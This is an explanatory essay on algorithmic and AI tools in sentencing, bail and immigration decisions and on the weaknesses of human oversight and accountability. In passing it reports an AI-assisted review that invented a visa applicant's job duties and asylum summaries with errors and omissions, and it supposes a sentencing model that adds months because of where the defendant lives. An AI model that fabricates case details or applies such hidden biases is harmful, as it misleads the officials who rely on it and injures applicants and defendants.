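Models can also be less dependable when the law depends on the meaning of an ordinary word. Posner mentioned a federal appeal judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that language models gave unstable answers to questions like this, and that the answers matched human judgments poorly.

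Models from different companies can disagree as sharply as the judges in San Francisco. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. If a court system bought one model for all its cases, people in the same position would probably get more similar answers than they do now, but the procurement office would have determined those answers by choosing the model, perhaps without knowing it.

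### Two years or four for the same theft

Only one of the recent experiments on language models had the models choose a prison term. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026), who was at a high school in New Jersey, tested whether facts that should not matter swayed five models. Liu aimed for ten valid answers to each prompt, so small differences could be due to chance.

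In the sentencing test, someone had systematically stolen from patients, and the only thing that changed was whether the thief was a receptionist or a doctor. These were the average sentences:

| Model | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years |

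The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4, never gave a usable answer. In earlier research, people had sentenced the defendant with the more prestigious job to about eight months more. Among the models, only DeepSeek showed a similar effect, adding about a year. It is debatable whether this effect is a bias, since a court might reasonably think that a doctor who steals from patients abuses their trust more seriously.

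The difference between models, shown down the columns, is more worrying. For the same theft, DeepSeek gave the receptionist about two years and Gemini gave nearly four, a much bigger difference than the one between the two jobs.

Other tests gave mixed results. The models awarded staff between 1.6 and 3 times as much compensation for discrimination if their employer was prestigious, while people had awarded 3 times as much. Most models were more inclined than people to rate a victim favourably. They rated a student as more moral if a classmate had broken her iPad, even though her own behaviour was the same.

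People also tend to judge a victim of sexual assault more harshly if she had at first consented to intimacy. A model without this bias would have an important advantage over human judges. Liu found no such penalty in the models, but only the two ChatGPT versions answered both variants of the question, and both gave every victim the top score of 9, so the test could reveal little about any difference.

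In a death-penalty case, an expert witness's Yale affiliation influenced the models less than it influenced people. But the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. A program can ignore the expert's university and still be far too erratic to decide death-penalty cases.

### Asylum decisions have no answer sheet

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed risk tools because missed court dates and new offences give a fairly clear standard for checking predictions. No such standard exists for whether a judgment is legally correct, and asylum decisions are probably the hardest to check.

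Visa decisions are easier to evaluate, because officials can check whether the people they admitted left on time. They can't check whether the applicants they refused would have done so. Bail decisions have the same problem, and researchers could use differences between lenient and strict visa officers to address it, as they do with bail judges.

An asylum officer rarely learns whether a decision was right. Suppose a man says that the police in his country tortured him for organising a strike and will do it again. If the officer grants asylum, the man stays, and nobody learns what would have happened to him at home. If the officer refuses and the man goes back, the authorities have no routine way of finding out what happens to him. Even if they did find out, it would be weak evidence. He might escape a real danger by hiding or by luck, and if the police did arrest him, that would not prove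 that his story about the strike was true.

Appeals can't establish whether an asylum decision was right, because a judge who overturns a refusal knows no more about the applicant's past than the papers and testimony reveal. Old decisions used as training data have the same limit. A program trained on the decisions of all 50 San Francisco judges would decide somewhere near their average, which depends on who happened to sit in that court. It would treat similar applicants alike, which would be a real improvement on a lottery. In the bail study, researchers could show that imitating the judges also produced better decisions because they could check who came back to court, but nobody could make that kind of check for asylum.

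### A simulation can't show how people would react

No machine sentenced a real person in these studies. The simulations used old cases, the language models decided invented ones, and judges still made the decisions in the only randomised field trial of a risk tool.

Full delegation would change what goes into case files. Police, prosecutors and defence lawyers wrote the existing files for a human reader. If a program set the sentence, a prosecutor would soon learn which charge or phrase added six months, and a defence lawyer would learn what cancelled the increase. A tool that was accurate on last year's files might do worse on files written to influence it.

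Full automation would also make it harder to find out how well the program was doing. Kleinberg and colleagues could test their program only because some judges had released people whom others would have jailed. If one program decided every bail case, it would jail everyone it considered dangerous, and no one could check whether it was wrong about them. A court that wanted to keep checking would have to release some of those people anyway, perhaps by lottery.

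## When a human must sign, who really decides?

Judges who receive a computer's recommendation mostly still decide for themselves, at least in the few American courts that researchers have studied. There is much less evidence about immigration officers, who handle more cases in less time, but some of it suggests that their sign-off can be a formality.

To tell whether an officer or the software is really deciding, researchers need to know what the officer would have decided without the software's recommendations. The officer's rate of agreement with the software isn't enough, since the recommendations may have been right.

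### The Wisconsin bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this question for bail in a randomized experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners, who act as judges at the first hearing after an arrest, saw the results of the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases. In the other half, a recommendation was still produced, but the commissioner didn't see it. Either way, the commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no money.

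Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

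The commissioners agreed with the tool's recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it. Showing it to them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, so most of the agreement in the right-hand column, about three-quarters of cases, would have occurred without the tool. They were especially willing to reject harsh advice. Of the 335 people for whom they saw a recommendation of cash bail, they gave 162 (48%) a signature bond instead, which is hard to reconcile with automation bias.

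The commissioners often overrode the recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that they were rejecting the right ones. The commissioners were also no better at predicting who would miss court or commit a crime when they had a recommendation than when they didn't.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, reached a similar result. The scores did influence some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when he didn't. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But 28% of people in the group with scores were accused of new crimes before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court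 dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change measurably either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have been good at separating risky people from safe ones, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail decisions may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the decision, in which case even a perfect commissioner with a perfect tool could barely have reduced crime. The trial is good evidence that judges don't simply defer to a score, but it was a poor test of whether a judge and a tool can do better together.

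### Virginia's judges use the score less

Judges in Virginia are free to ignore the state's sentencing tool for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the tool but systematically departed from its recommendations. The researchers detected no overall fall in imprisonment or gain in public safety.

As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the study, an offender's age, job and marital status all predicted more lenient treatment than the tool recommended, while black offenders got longer sentences. The leniency may reflect a difference in aims, since courts often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence even though it raises a risk score. No such difference justifies adding months because an offender is black, so the freedom to override the tool leaves room for a judge's prejudice as well as mercy.

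In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time. People often worry about the opposite, that officials will rely on software more as they get used to it. Laboratory studies also tend to find that algorithmic advice has small effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who received such advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

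Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no evidence so far that judges rely too heavily on risk tools. That seems right, but the studies cover a handful of tools, nearly all American, and each gives the judge a score or a short recommendation. None of the studies tested a language model that drafts the sentencing remarks, and a draft would be harder to ignore than a score or a short recommendation.

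### When the software could no longer recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in 2013. An officer entered details such as the person's criminal record, family ties and health. The software rated how dangerous the person was and how likely they were to abscond, and recommended whether to detain or release them. Officers and their supervisors could override the recommendation.

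In 2017 ICE removed the option to recommend release from its software, as Reuters revealed in 2018. The software could still recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. Officers kept the power to release people, but no longer had a recommendation to support them.

The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued over detention by ICE's New York office, obtained figures for people the software had rated low-risk. The office released about 47% of them before mid-2017 and about 3% afterwards.

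In early 2017 the Trump administration told the officers to detain more people. They may have stopped releasing people because of that instruction, rather than because they were following the software, and ICE may have changed the software to match. In that case managers really made the decision, not the software or the officers. The officers' rate of agreement with the software doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would have been high after 2017 either way.

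### Green files and red files

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate British visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on the applicant's nationality. An officer decided every application, but red ones received more scrutiny and usually took longer.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, two campaign groups, challenged the tool in court. They said it relied on a secret list of suspect nationalities and reinforced its own results, because refusals made a nationality look riskier. The Home Office disputed their criticisms but stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court ruled.

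The groups' argument holds even if no officer is lazy or prejudiced. Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries have a serious flaw in their papers. Applications from one country are rated green and get a quick check, which finds a third of the flaws. Applications from the other are rated red and get a careful check, which finds nine-tenths. Officers will refuse about 3% of the first group and 9% of the second. Every refusal is correct, but the refusal figures make the second country look about three times as risky. If officials use those figures to set next year's colours, its applications will stay red. No single override could correct this, because the errors are in the applications that officers approved too quickly.

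A newer British tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends cases for enforcement action, including removal from the country. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button. The Home Office says that the tool follows fixed rules and that a person reviews each recommendation.

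Asking officials to explain why they rejected a tool's recommendation is sensible, since their explanations can reveal faults in the tool. But an official with 60 cases to finish before going home will notice that rejecting takes longer than accepting. Asking for a one-sentence explanation of either decision would give managers the same information without favouring acceptance.

### Fifty pages reduced to a summary

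Some tools can influence the outcome without recommending one. The Home Office has developed one language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and another that answers officers' questions about conditions in applicants' home countries. The officer who decides the case may not be the person who conducted the interview, so the summary could give the officer their first impression of the applicant.

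In the pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate. For the country search tool, the Home Office instead reported that 5% of users said they were not confident in its accuracy. That figure measures officers' confidence, so the tool's actual error rate could be higher or lower.

Both figures appear in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion of March 2026 commissioned by Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The opinion therefore isn't a neutral assessment, but its main criticisms are specific. The summary doesn't link its statements to the relevant places in the transcript, and the lawyers found no clear instruction that officers must read the transcript in full. Applicants don't see the summary and apparently don't know it exists, so they can't correct it.

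At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases were awaiting a first decision. If the Home Office had used the tool to summarise every case, and the error rate had matched the pilot's, nearly 5,600 summaries would have been inaccurate. The harm from these errors is unclear, because the published figure doesn't distinguish a wrong date from a missing account of torture.

An omission is particularly hard to catch. Suppose an applicant says on page 31 that the police came looking for him at his brother's house after he fled. This shows that they were still interested in him, but the summary leaves it out, and the officer can't correct an omission he doesn't know about. The opinion cites research suggesting that language models often give too little weight to the middle of long texts and handle poorly what a speaker only implies, both of which matter in an asylum interview.

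British law requires the officer to consider all the material evidence. According to the opinion, a refusal that relied on a defective summary could therefore be unlawful, and failing to tell applicants about the tools is probably unfair. The officer could check the summary by reading all 50 pages of the transcript, but that would lose most of the time the summary was meant to save. A summary with page references would be a better compromise, because the officer could check the statements that mattered most, although the references wouldn't help with anything the summary left out.

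### Chinook and the two-minute file

Canadian visa officers often use Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the immigration department's case system and helps officers prepare their reasons. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and doesn't make or recommend decisions. The worry is that it lets officers refuse people very quickly, in stock phrases.

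In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal department figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application, a category that includes visitor visas. If the figures are correct, an officer would have under two minutes to review Nasrin's bank statements, her employer's letter and her travel history. Ziaie Moayyed also thinks that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk.

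Applicants have challenged Chinook in court. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that officials had used AI, through Chinook, to help reach the decision. The Federal Court rejected this argument because the evidence showed that an officer had decided the case. It added that the use of AI doesn't determine whether a decision is reasonable.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes what has happened since. In *Raja*, the court wanted proof that Chinook had made the officer miss something important, and the applicant had none. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly stock language that Chinook appeared to have generated. The judge said that such language isn't automatically improper, but overturned the refusal because the reasons were illogical. Applicants also won in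 *Khosravi* and *Mehrara*, where officers hadn't properly addressed the applicants' detailed study plans. The court didn't find that Chinook had caused the mistake in either case.

Under these rulings, an applicant can win without knowing anything about the software if the reasons for a refusal ignore the evidence. The rulings are much less useful to someone whose refusal came with plausible reasons but began with a risk flag. That person would have to prove a link between the tool and the decision, and the department has systematically deleted material that the tool generated. The judge in *Mehrara* cautioned that deleting this material may not be best practice, particularly when it includes risk indicators.

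A 2026 study from the University of Toronto suggests that most applicants never get that far. It compared the department's official assessment of its visa-sorting system with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. The assessment emphasised transparency and human oversight. On the forums, applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how much money they needed in the bank, or whether their nationality had counted against them. People who post on Reddit aren't typical of all applicants, and those with a refusal are probably more likely to post. But the posts show that official documents about a system can leave the people it affects guessing about their own cases.

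The department replied that its tools are mainly rules-based, operate under human oversight and don't make or alter decisions. It said it trains officers to assess everyone fairly whatever their country, publishes assessments of its systems, gives refused applicants written reasons and lets them ask for reconsideration. The court cases show that written reasons are a safeguard, but they don't normally include how software sorted the file, and Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, says there is no formal way to challenge the sorting. The department's claim that its tools make no decisions is also hard to reconcile with its own account of software that approves the eligibility of routine visitors.

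The department also said that officers may not use generative AI to decide applications. In March the Toronto Star reported that a permanent residence applicant was refused after an AI-assisted review that contained made-up details of her job duties. If the report is accurate, human sign-off failed at its simplest task, comparing the output with the file.

### Review can add errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restricted "solely" automated decisions. He found that policymakers often invoked human rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that people could provide the required oversight.

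Green argues that human oversight doesn't give the protection it is meant to provide, because most research suggests that people can't reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that because the rules allow an algorithm as long as someone oversees it, an agency can adopt a tool that it couldn't defend on its own merits. If critics object that the tool is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an officer checks every case. Green adds that this arrangement lets agencies and software companies shift the blame to that officer.

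The court studies weaken one part of this argument, since the judges did not defer much to the recommendations. But the studies don't show that the oversight rules work, because a reviewer can fail by rejecting good recommendations as well as by accepting bad ones.

Suppose a program makes 100,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers fix 30% of the wrong ones but also reverse 2% of the correct ones.

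| | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5,000 |
| Errors that reviewers fix | −1,500 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reverse (2% of 95,000) | +1,900 |
| Errors after review | 5,400 |

Review has increased the total number of errors by 400, even though these hypothetical reviewers are 15 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Because there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, review would reduce errors only if they were more than 19 times as likely.

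The same reviewers would be useful with a worse program. If 20% of its recommendations were wrong, they would fix 6,000 errors and add 1,600, cutting the total from 20,000 to 15,600. Human review can therefore help when an agency first adopts a mediocre tool and become harmful as the tool improves, unless the reviewers improve too.

The override rate wouldn't show any of this. In the first example, reviewers reverse 3,400 of 100,000 recommendations. A critic might call that 3.4% rate rubber-stamping, and the agency might call it careful supervision of a good tool, but neither could tell from it that the reviewers were adding mistakes.

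Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. If all 100,000 recommendations were for removal from the country, reviewers would have saved 1,500 people from wrongful removal and let 1,900 stay who had no right to. Many people would accept that exchange, because a wrongful removal can end in torture. The same figures would be much harder to accept if all the recommendations were for granting protection, because reviewers would have refused 1,900 people who needed it.

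### Checking the work or dividing it

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. Before adopting a tool for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency couldn't use the tool without approval. Under this system, the Home Office would have had to explain what error rate was acceptable for asylum summaries before officers used them. A determined agency could still write a persuasive justification for a poor tool, so the outcome would depend heavily on who gave the approval.

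It might be better to give the person and the software separate, whole tasks than to have both work on the same one. Agencies tend to bring in software for things that people do badly, such as estimating probabilities or remembering every detail of a long file, and these are also the things people are worst at checking. People pay less attention when they watch a system that is usually right, and an officer who only checks drafts may slowly lose the ability to write a good decision. Software could instead transcribe an interview and find the relevant country reports, while the officer alone would read the transcript and judge whether the applicant was telling the truth.

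The British travel permit already works partly like this, since officials investigate only the applications that the software hasn't granted.

Dividing the work makes it clearer who did what, but somebody still has to test whether the software does its part well enough. Its errors can spoil the human's part, as a mistranscribed answer could in an asylum interview. Some tasks are also hard to divide. In a sentence for assault, the facts, the blame and the length of the term depend on one another, so a program that proposes only the number of months is already relying on some assessment of the facts and the blame. In such cases an agency may have to give the whole task to either a person or a machine.

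### What makes a signature count?

The reviewer first needs information that the software didn't use or might have got wrong. A bail judge gets some by seeing the defendant and hearing from a lawyer, but even a conscientious officer can't find a mistake in a risk band or a summary if that is all he receives. He also needs the original documents and the reasons for the flag, and the applicant should have a chance to reply before the decision takes effect.

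The reviewer's incentives also matter. Judges have secure jobs, and nobody disciplines them for rejecting a risk score. An immigration officer may have a daily target and a manager who asks about every override. If overriding the system takes extra time or causes the officer trouble, and agreeing with it does neither, a low override rate is unsurprising. The officer also needs the authority to change the result, which the law in many places already requires.

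An agency can test whether these conditions are met. It could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did, and compare the decisions. It could also put files with known mistakes into the queue, then count how many mistakes the reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reverse. In asylum cases, this second test would be limited to plain errors, such as a summary that contradicts the transcript, because nobody has a list of the right outcomes.

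Giving officers enough time to review each file is the expensive condition. At two minutes each, 100,000 files take about 3,300 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time officers. At half an hour each, they take 50,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 officers. An agency that bought the software to save on staff will be tempted to hire only two officers.

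## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong?

A state can nearly always find someone to answer for a wrong automated decision, because people write the law, buy the software and switch it on. But when two governments got automated benefits decisions badly wrong on a large scale, in failures that didn't require advanced AI, the victims waited years for the errors to be put right, taxpayers paid most of the cost, and few of the people in charge faced consequences.

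### Explaining, facing consequences and repairing harm

Accountability has several parts, and a government can provide one without the others. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question and judge that conduct, and consequences may follow. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are good at getting harm repaired, and because bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty. Transparency alone doesn't meet his definition, so an agency that publishes its code has not been held to account if no particular body has to examine it.

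Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies this definition to algorithms in government, and counts both sanctions for those at fault and redress for the people harmed as consequences. It helps to distinguish the two, because either can happen without the other. The Home Office could partly repair the harm to a man it wrongly deported by compensating him, without punishing anyone, or it could sack an official and leave the man abroad with no redress.

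Suppose a future act of Parliament lets software sentence people for assault and order immigration removals, with no human involved in individual cases. A language model gives Terry 38 months in prison when the proper sentence was 24. Nobody wrote a rule about the estate where he lives, but later tests show that the model adds months to the sentence whenever a file mentions it, because many old files from there concerned a gang.

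Yonas, a cook in Cardiff, has refugee status. The removals program matches people by name and date of birth. It attaches another man's refused asylum claim to Yonas's record and orders his removal to Eritrea, where the army jails him for avoiding conscription.

| | What it knew | What it controlled | Who can sanction it | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | That some errors would happen, but not these | Whether to allow automation, and on what conditions | Voters | It can change the law, pay compensation and cancel sentences |
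| Agency | Could have found both faults by testing | The choice of software, the data and the off switch | Ministers, parliament, courts | It can correct records, pay compensation and try to bring Yonas back |
| Supplier | Most about the software, perhaps little about its use | Design, training and updates | The agency, through the contract; courts in some cases | It can fix the software and pay if the contract or the law requires it |
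| Supervising official | Weekly totals, not individual cases | Perhaps a power to pause the system | The employer | Very little |
| Appeal body | Nothing until someone appealed | Nothing beforehand | Higher courts can overrule it | It can shorten Terry's sentence, but has no power in Eritrea |

The agency is most to blame. It could have rerun Terry's file with a different address and used a fingerprint check to tell Yonas apart from the other man. The supervising official had little control but is much easier to discipline than a legislature.

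The power to cancel sentences would resemble what Parliament did in 2024, when it quashed the convictions of hundreds of people who had run post offices. The courts had convicted them with the help of evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines which learn create harms for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the best-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

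1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the instructions. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.
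4. If the machine is a neural network, nobody can look up what it has learned and correct it, as they could with a list of written rules.
5. When such a machine causes harm because of something it learned, there may be nobody who had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually keep average waits as short as possible, but could not have foreseen that particular wait.

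Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Having an expert check every diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but the program is needed only because no expert is available. Governments face a similar difficulty when they automate decisions to save on staff and then promise that staff will check every one.

The argument doesn't apply to Yonas. The agency wrote the matching rule, and anyone could have predicted that two men might share a name and a birthday. The argument fits Terry's case better, because the model learned its rule about the estate from old files. But Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, and a court would presumably use a fixed version of a model. The court's staff could test that version on thousands of files before using it to sentence anyone. They might still miss the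 rule about the estate, since they would have to guess which of many details to vary.

Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. This concession weakens his argument more than he allows. A government that uses an unpredictable program to imprison people usually knows the program is unpredictable. The government may not be to blame for the precise error in Terry's case, but it chose to expose him to errors of that kind.

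In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher argued that robots could create a "retribution gap". When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want to punish whoever deserves it, but a robot can't deserve punishment and a programmer who took reasonable care doesn't. Danaher worried that people would then punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. Compensation wouldn't close this gap, because a fully compensated victim can still feel that someone ought to be punished.

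### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, in culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability (who can explain their actions to other people), public accountability (which officials answer to a public forum) and active responsibility (who has a duty to prevent harm). Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the extra 14 months in Terry's sentence, but a minister can still explain to Parliament why the department bought the model, and the agency can look for other people from the estate.

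Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. On his view, holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding that someone put things right. Designers and officials can take part in most of these even if they didn't foresee the particular harm.

In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in the responsibility gap to say more precisely when it arises and to explain why it would be so bad if it did. The second challenge is fair for lifts, because societies already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault and spread the cost through insurance and taxes, as Matthias himself points out. It is less persuasive for prison, because a state that locks Terry up owes him a justification for every month, even if every programmer was careful.

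These replies show that people remain responsible, but Terry may still never get an answer from them. If forty people each made a small, defensible choice, each can blame the other thirty-nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what went wrong.

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest an accident a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the public blames the operator, the technology and its makers keep their reputations. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots had to take over in confusing conditions.

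The official who supervises Terry's sentencing program could easily end up in this position. He sees the week's totals and has no time to open a file, but his job title includes the word "oversight". Busuioc cites research suggesting that automated tools can act as a "moral buffer" that makes their users feel less responsible for the result. The official may therefore worry too little about the program's decisions and still take more blame than he deserves when one is wrong.

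### Secret formulas

A supplier can withhold information that every later stage of accountability depends on. Nishi's *Privatizing Sentencing* (2019) found that at least twenty American states used algorithms to predict reoffending in bail, parole or sentencing, often under licence from private companies. The developers make policy choices when they build these tools, but the US Constitution mainly restrains governments. A company can therefore influence a sentence without having to follow the rules that bind the judge, which Nishi calls an accountability gap.

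In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a secret formula partly because the judge knew no more about it than the defendant did, which put them on an equal footing. Their lack of knowledge also meant that nobody in the courtroom could test the formula.

Nishi's solution draws on the private delegation doctrine, a set of 1930s limits on giving private parties government power without public control. She proposes that legislators follow its principles and rewrite the statutes so that judges can understand the scores they receive. The doctrine has been largely dormant since the New Deal, so a defendant probably couldn't rely on the courts to revive it.

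Busuioc says that agencies which buy secret systems can no longer meet their own duties to disclose information and give reasons. They often gain little accuracy in return. In research she cites, simple formulas using two or three facts about a person predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did with its long questionnaire. An agency buying risk scores can therefore often refuse any system it is not allowed to explain. Refusing is harder with language models, because a supplier that disclosed every number in the model might still be unable to explain why Terry got a 38-month sentence.

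### Was there a decision at all?

An Australian case raises the possibility that a computer-generated letter is not a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax plus interest. In 2014 the tax office sent him a letter saying it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. An official had typed some details into a template, and the computer had produced the text. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

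In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and some outward sign of that conclusion. The official had never considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision binding the tax office. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

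Pintarich lost a benefit that the letter had promised him. The same reasoning could help or hurt someone like Yonas. If no human concluded that he should leave, he could argue that the removal order had no legal force. But if the law allows appeals only against "decisions", the agency could argue that he has nothing to appeal.

A legislature can prevent this problem, as Australia's did for visas with a law that treats the computer's decisions as the minister's own. This makes it clear whose decision it is, although the minister may be no better than anyone else at explaining it.

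### Phillips v. Parlade

In August 2026 an American federal court held that a judge could not be sued even if she had left a ruling entirely to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself, had been a party to a divorce case before Judge Mari Parlade in Nevada. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Parlade denied five of his motions as frivolous in a single document, because they lacked the required words "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said that his motions contained the words, but not all in capitals. He concluded that AI had reviewed the motions and that the judge had never checked the result.

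The evidence that the judge used AI is thin. A hurried clerk could make the same mistake, and so could an ordinary word search, which is more likely than a language model to mishandle capital letters. Berman (2026) adds in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that no fact in the federal ruling supports the claim that she used AI at all. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the magistrate judge who first considered the lawsuit counted at least ten federal cases that Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of which he had won.

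American judges are immune from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority, so District Judge Gloria Navarro didn't need to find out what had happened. The immunity doesn't cover nonjudicial acts or acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought could not be a judicial act.

Navarro looked at the type of act instead of the thinking behind it. The test Berman sets out has four parts: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case met this test, and Navarro dismissed the lawsuit permanently.

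Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that she also did not decide whether a judge may lawfully use it. The ruling also leaves open whether the five denials were correct, whether an order written wholly by AI would survive an appeal, and whether a judge who issued one should face discipline. She declined to consider a separate objection under the Rooker-Feldman doctrine, which stops lower federal courts from reviewing state-court judgments.

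In that case, a human judge had also issued the ruling in her own name. If a legislature replaced the judge with software, Terry might try to sue the agency or the supplier, and they would probably claim her immunity on the ground that their software was doing her job. The immunity is usually justified by the need for judges to decide cases without fear of being sued. That is much less convincing for a company that sells sentencing software, since some fear of lawsuits might make it test its product more carefully.

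### Robodebt

A case from Australia tests these theories, though it concerns benefits, not prison or removal. From 2015 to 2019 the government used income averaging to claim money back from people on benefits, in a scheme nicknamed Robodebt. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose Kylie earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If she can't prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, she receives a debt notice. After the government expanded the scheme in 2016, officials no longer checked most of these cases before sending the notice.

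The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people, and collected about A$750 million of it. Recipients began complaining publicly at the end of 2016. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't change its method or appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other recipients had no way of knowing about the ruling. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

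Taxpayers covered the refunds and another A$112 million under a class-action settlement that the court approved in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

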